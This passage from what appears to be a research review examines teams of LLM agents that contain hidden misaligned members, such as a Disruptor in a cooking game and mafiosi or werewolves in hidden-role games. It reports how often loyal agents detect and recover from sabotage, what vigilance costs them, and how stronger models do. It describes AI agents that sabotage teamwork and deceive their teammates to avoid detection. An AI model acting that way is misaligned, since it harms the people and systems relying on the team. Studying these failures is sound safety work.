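The detection rates look excellent, but they count a correction aimed at Player 2 as detection, which is a low bar. A teammate might ask Player 2 for a tomato several times without working out why the tomatoes never arrive. With the Disruptor, the cause lay several steps before the visible problem, and agents repeated the same request without new information in 64 of 90 episodes. Teams also took longer to notice the Disruptor, at around the 77th of a possible 250 actions, compared with roughly the 50th for the other two.

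Teams clearly recovered only from the Reneger. They recovered a little from the Misallocator, and any recovery from the Disruptor was too small to distinguish from none. In almost half of the corrections in the Reneger episodes, the speaker changed its own plans, for example by announcing that it would serve the soup itself. Heo and colleagues conclude that it helps to name the culprit and describe the problem in the same message. Their evidence is a correlation, and the Reneger's faults may be easier both to describe and to work around.

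More vigilance hurt teams that had no misaligned member. They served 5.0 soups instead of 8.0 when Heo and colleagues told the agents to identify whoever was causing a breakdown and address that agent directly. The agents treated ordinary delays as somebody's fault, and every accusation interrupted both the accuser and the accused.

The same instructions raised the Misallocator teams' average from 5.0 to 6.5 soups and the Disruptor teams' from 2.7 to 4.8, but made almost no difference with the Reneger. The Disruptor gain is uncertain because the 2.7 average comes from a comparison of 30 pairs of episodes, while the table gives an average of 4.7 over 90 episodes under ordinary instructions. If 4.7 is more typical, the extra vigilance made almost no difference to the Disruptor teams either.

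A team that is rarely compromised could easily lose more from this kind of vigilance than it gains. By Heo and colleagues' most favorable figures, a vigilant team loses 3.0 soups when everyone is loyal and gains 2.1 when there is a Disruptor. Vigilance would therefore produce a net gain only if more than about 59 percent of teams contained a Disruptor.

### Whether hardness explains the failures

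These failures do not demonstrate computational hardness. Hardness theorems are about whole families of games, so no result from one small game could confirm such a theorem. In most of these experiments, the loyal members also had a simple plan available.

| Game | A simple plan for the loyal members | What the compromised members did |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing on a number | Adopt the opening number of the first agent to propose one | Proposed disruptive numbers |
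| Stag hunt | Choose Stag until someone plays Hare, then play Hare | Always said "stag" and played Hare |
| Mafia | Draw a random player from simultaneously announced numbers | Tried to win, but rarely imitated the citizens |
| Cooking | None known | Followed a fixed bad habit |

The agents failed to find or follow these plans, which is a problem of judgment and coordination. Only the cooking game is complicated enough that the best plan might be hard to compute, and Heo and colleagues compared their teams with one another, not with the best possible team.

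The experiments don't contradict the theory when talk helps, either. Huang and Xiao's mafiosi left obvious clues, so the citizens could learn something from a public conversation that would have told them nothing about a perfect imitator. A better mafia could take that advantage away. (Nobody asked the agents to try anything like the cryptographic procedures that Carminati and colleagues expect the best teams to use.)

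### Results with stronger models

Most of the models in these experiments were small, and newer ones had replaced nearly all of them by the end of 2026. Results from Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.2-3B, Mixtral and GPT-4o are weak evidence of what the best current agents can do.

Teams without a traitor reached agreement far more often with a newer model. Jones, Edwards and Hoffmann (2026), in *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives*, asked 36 agents to agree on red or blue within 50 rounds. Half the agents earned slightly more if the group chose red and half if it chose blue, but no agent earned anything unless the choice was unanimous. Six older open models reached agreement in 165 of 2,160 games (7.6 percent). ChatGPT 5.6-sol did so in 129 of 180 (71.7 percent), even though its games never allowed group-wide messaging, the setting that helped the open models most.

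ChatGPT 5.6-sol stuck to its preferred color less and followed the majority of its neighbors more. But it never reached agreement in the 30 games played without messages on a network of nine tight groups of four. It succeeded in 86 percent of the rest. The structure of the network could therefore make even a capable model fail at a game that any team could win by agreeing beforehand to choose red.

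A larger model isn't always a better teammate. In the cooking game, the full GPT-5.4 served slightly fewer soups than the mini version, apparently because it spent more time deliberating. The Disruptor did the most harm and took the longest to notice with GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and a Qwen3.5 model, as it did with the mini version.

In games with hidden traitors, stronger models may play both sides better. In *Game Arena*, Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026) ran about 31,000 eight-player games of Werewolf, another name for Mafia, with leading models from February 2026. Their version had two werewolves, a doctor, and a seer who can learn other players' roles. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash did best overall, both as villagers and as werewolves. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast did poorly as the seer, perhaps because they struggled to share what they knew without attracting suspicion.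 GPT-5 mini came last and did badly in every role.

Yet GPT-5-mini did well in *SocialGym* (2026), where 77 percent of its votes as a villager named a werewolf, compared with 39 percent for random votes. The 77 percent includes votes cast as a seer, who has private information, and it also depends on how well the werewolves hide. In another of *SocialGym*'s hidden-role games, the same model did no better than chance.

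Few experiments have put a skilled saboteur among strong loyal agents. Lee and colleagues' strongest agents, for example, faced only adversaries that repeated irrelevant answers. Huang and Xiao instead gave the mafiosi the stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5, in a set of 30 Mafia games, while the citizens kept Claude Haiku 4.5. The citizens' win rate fell by 22 percentage points, with a margin of error from 2 to 42.
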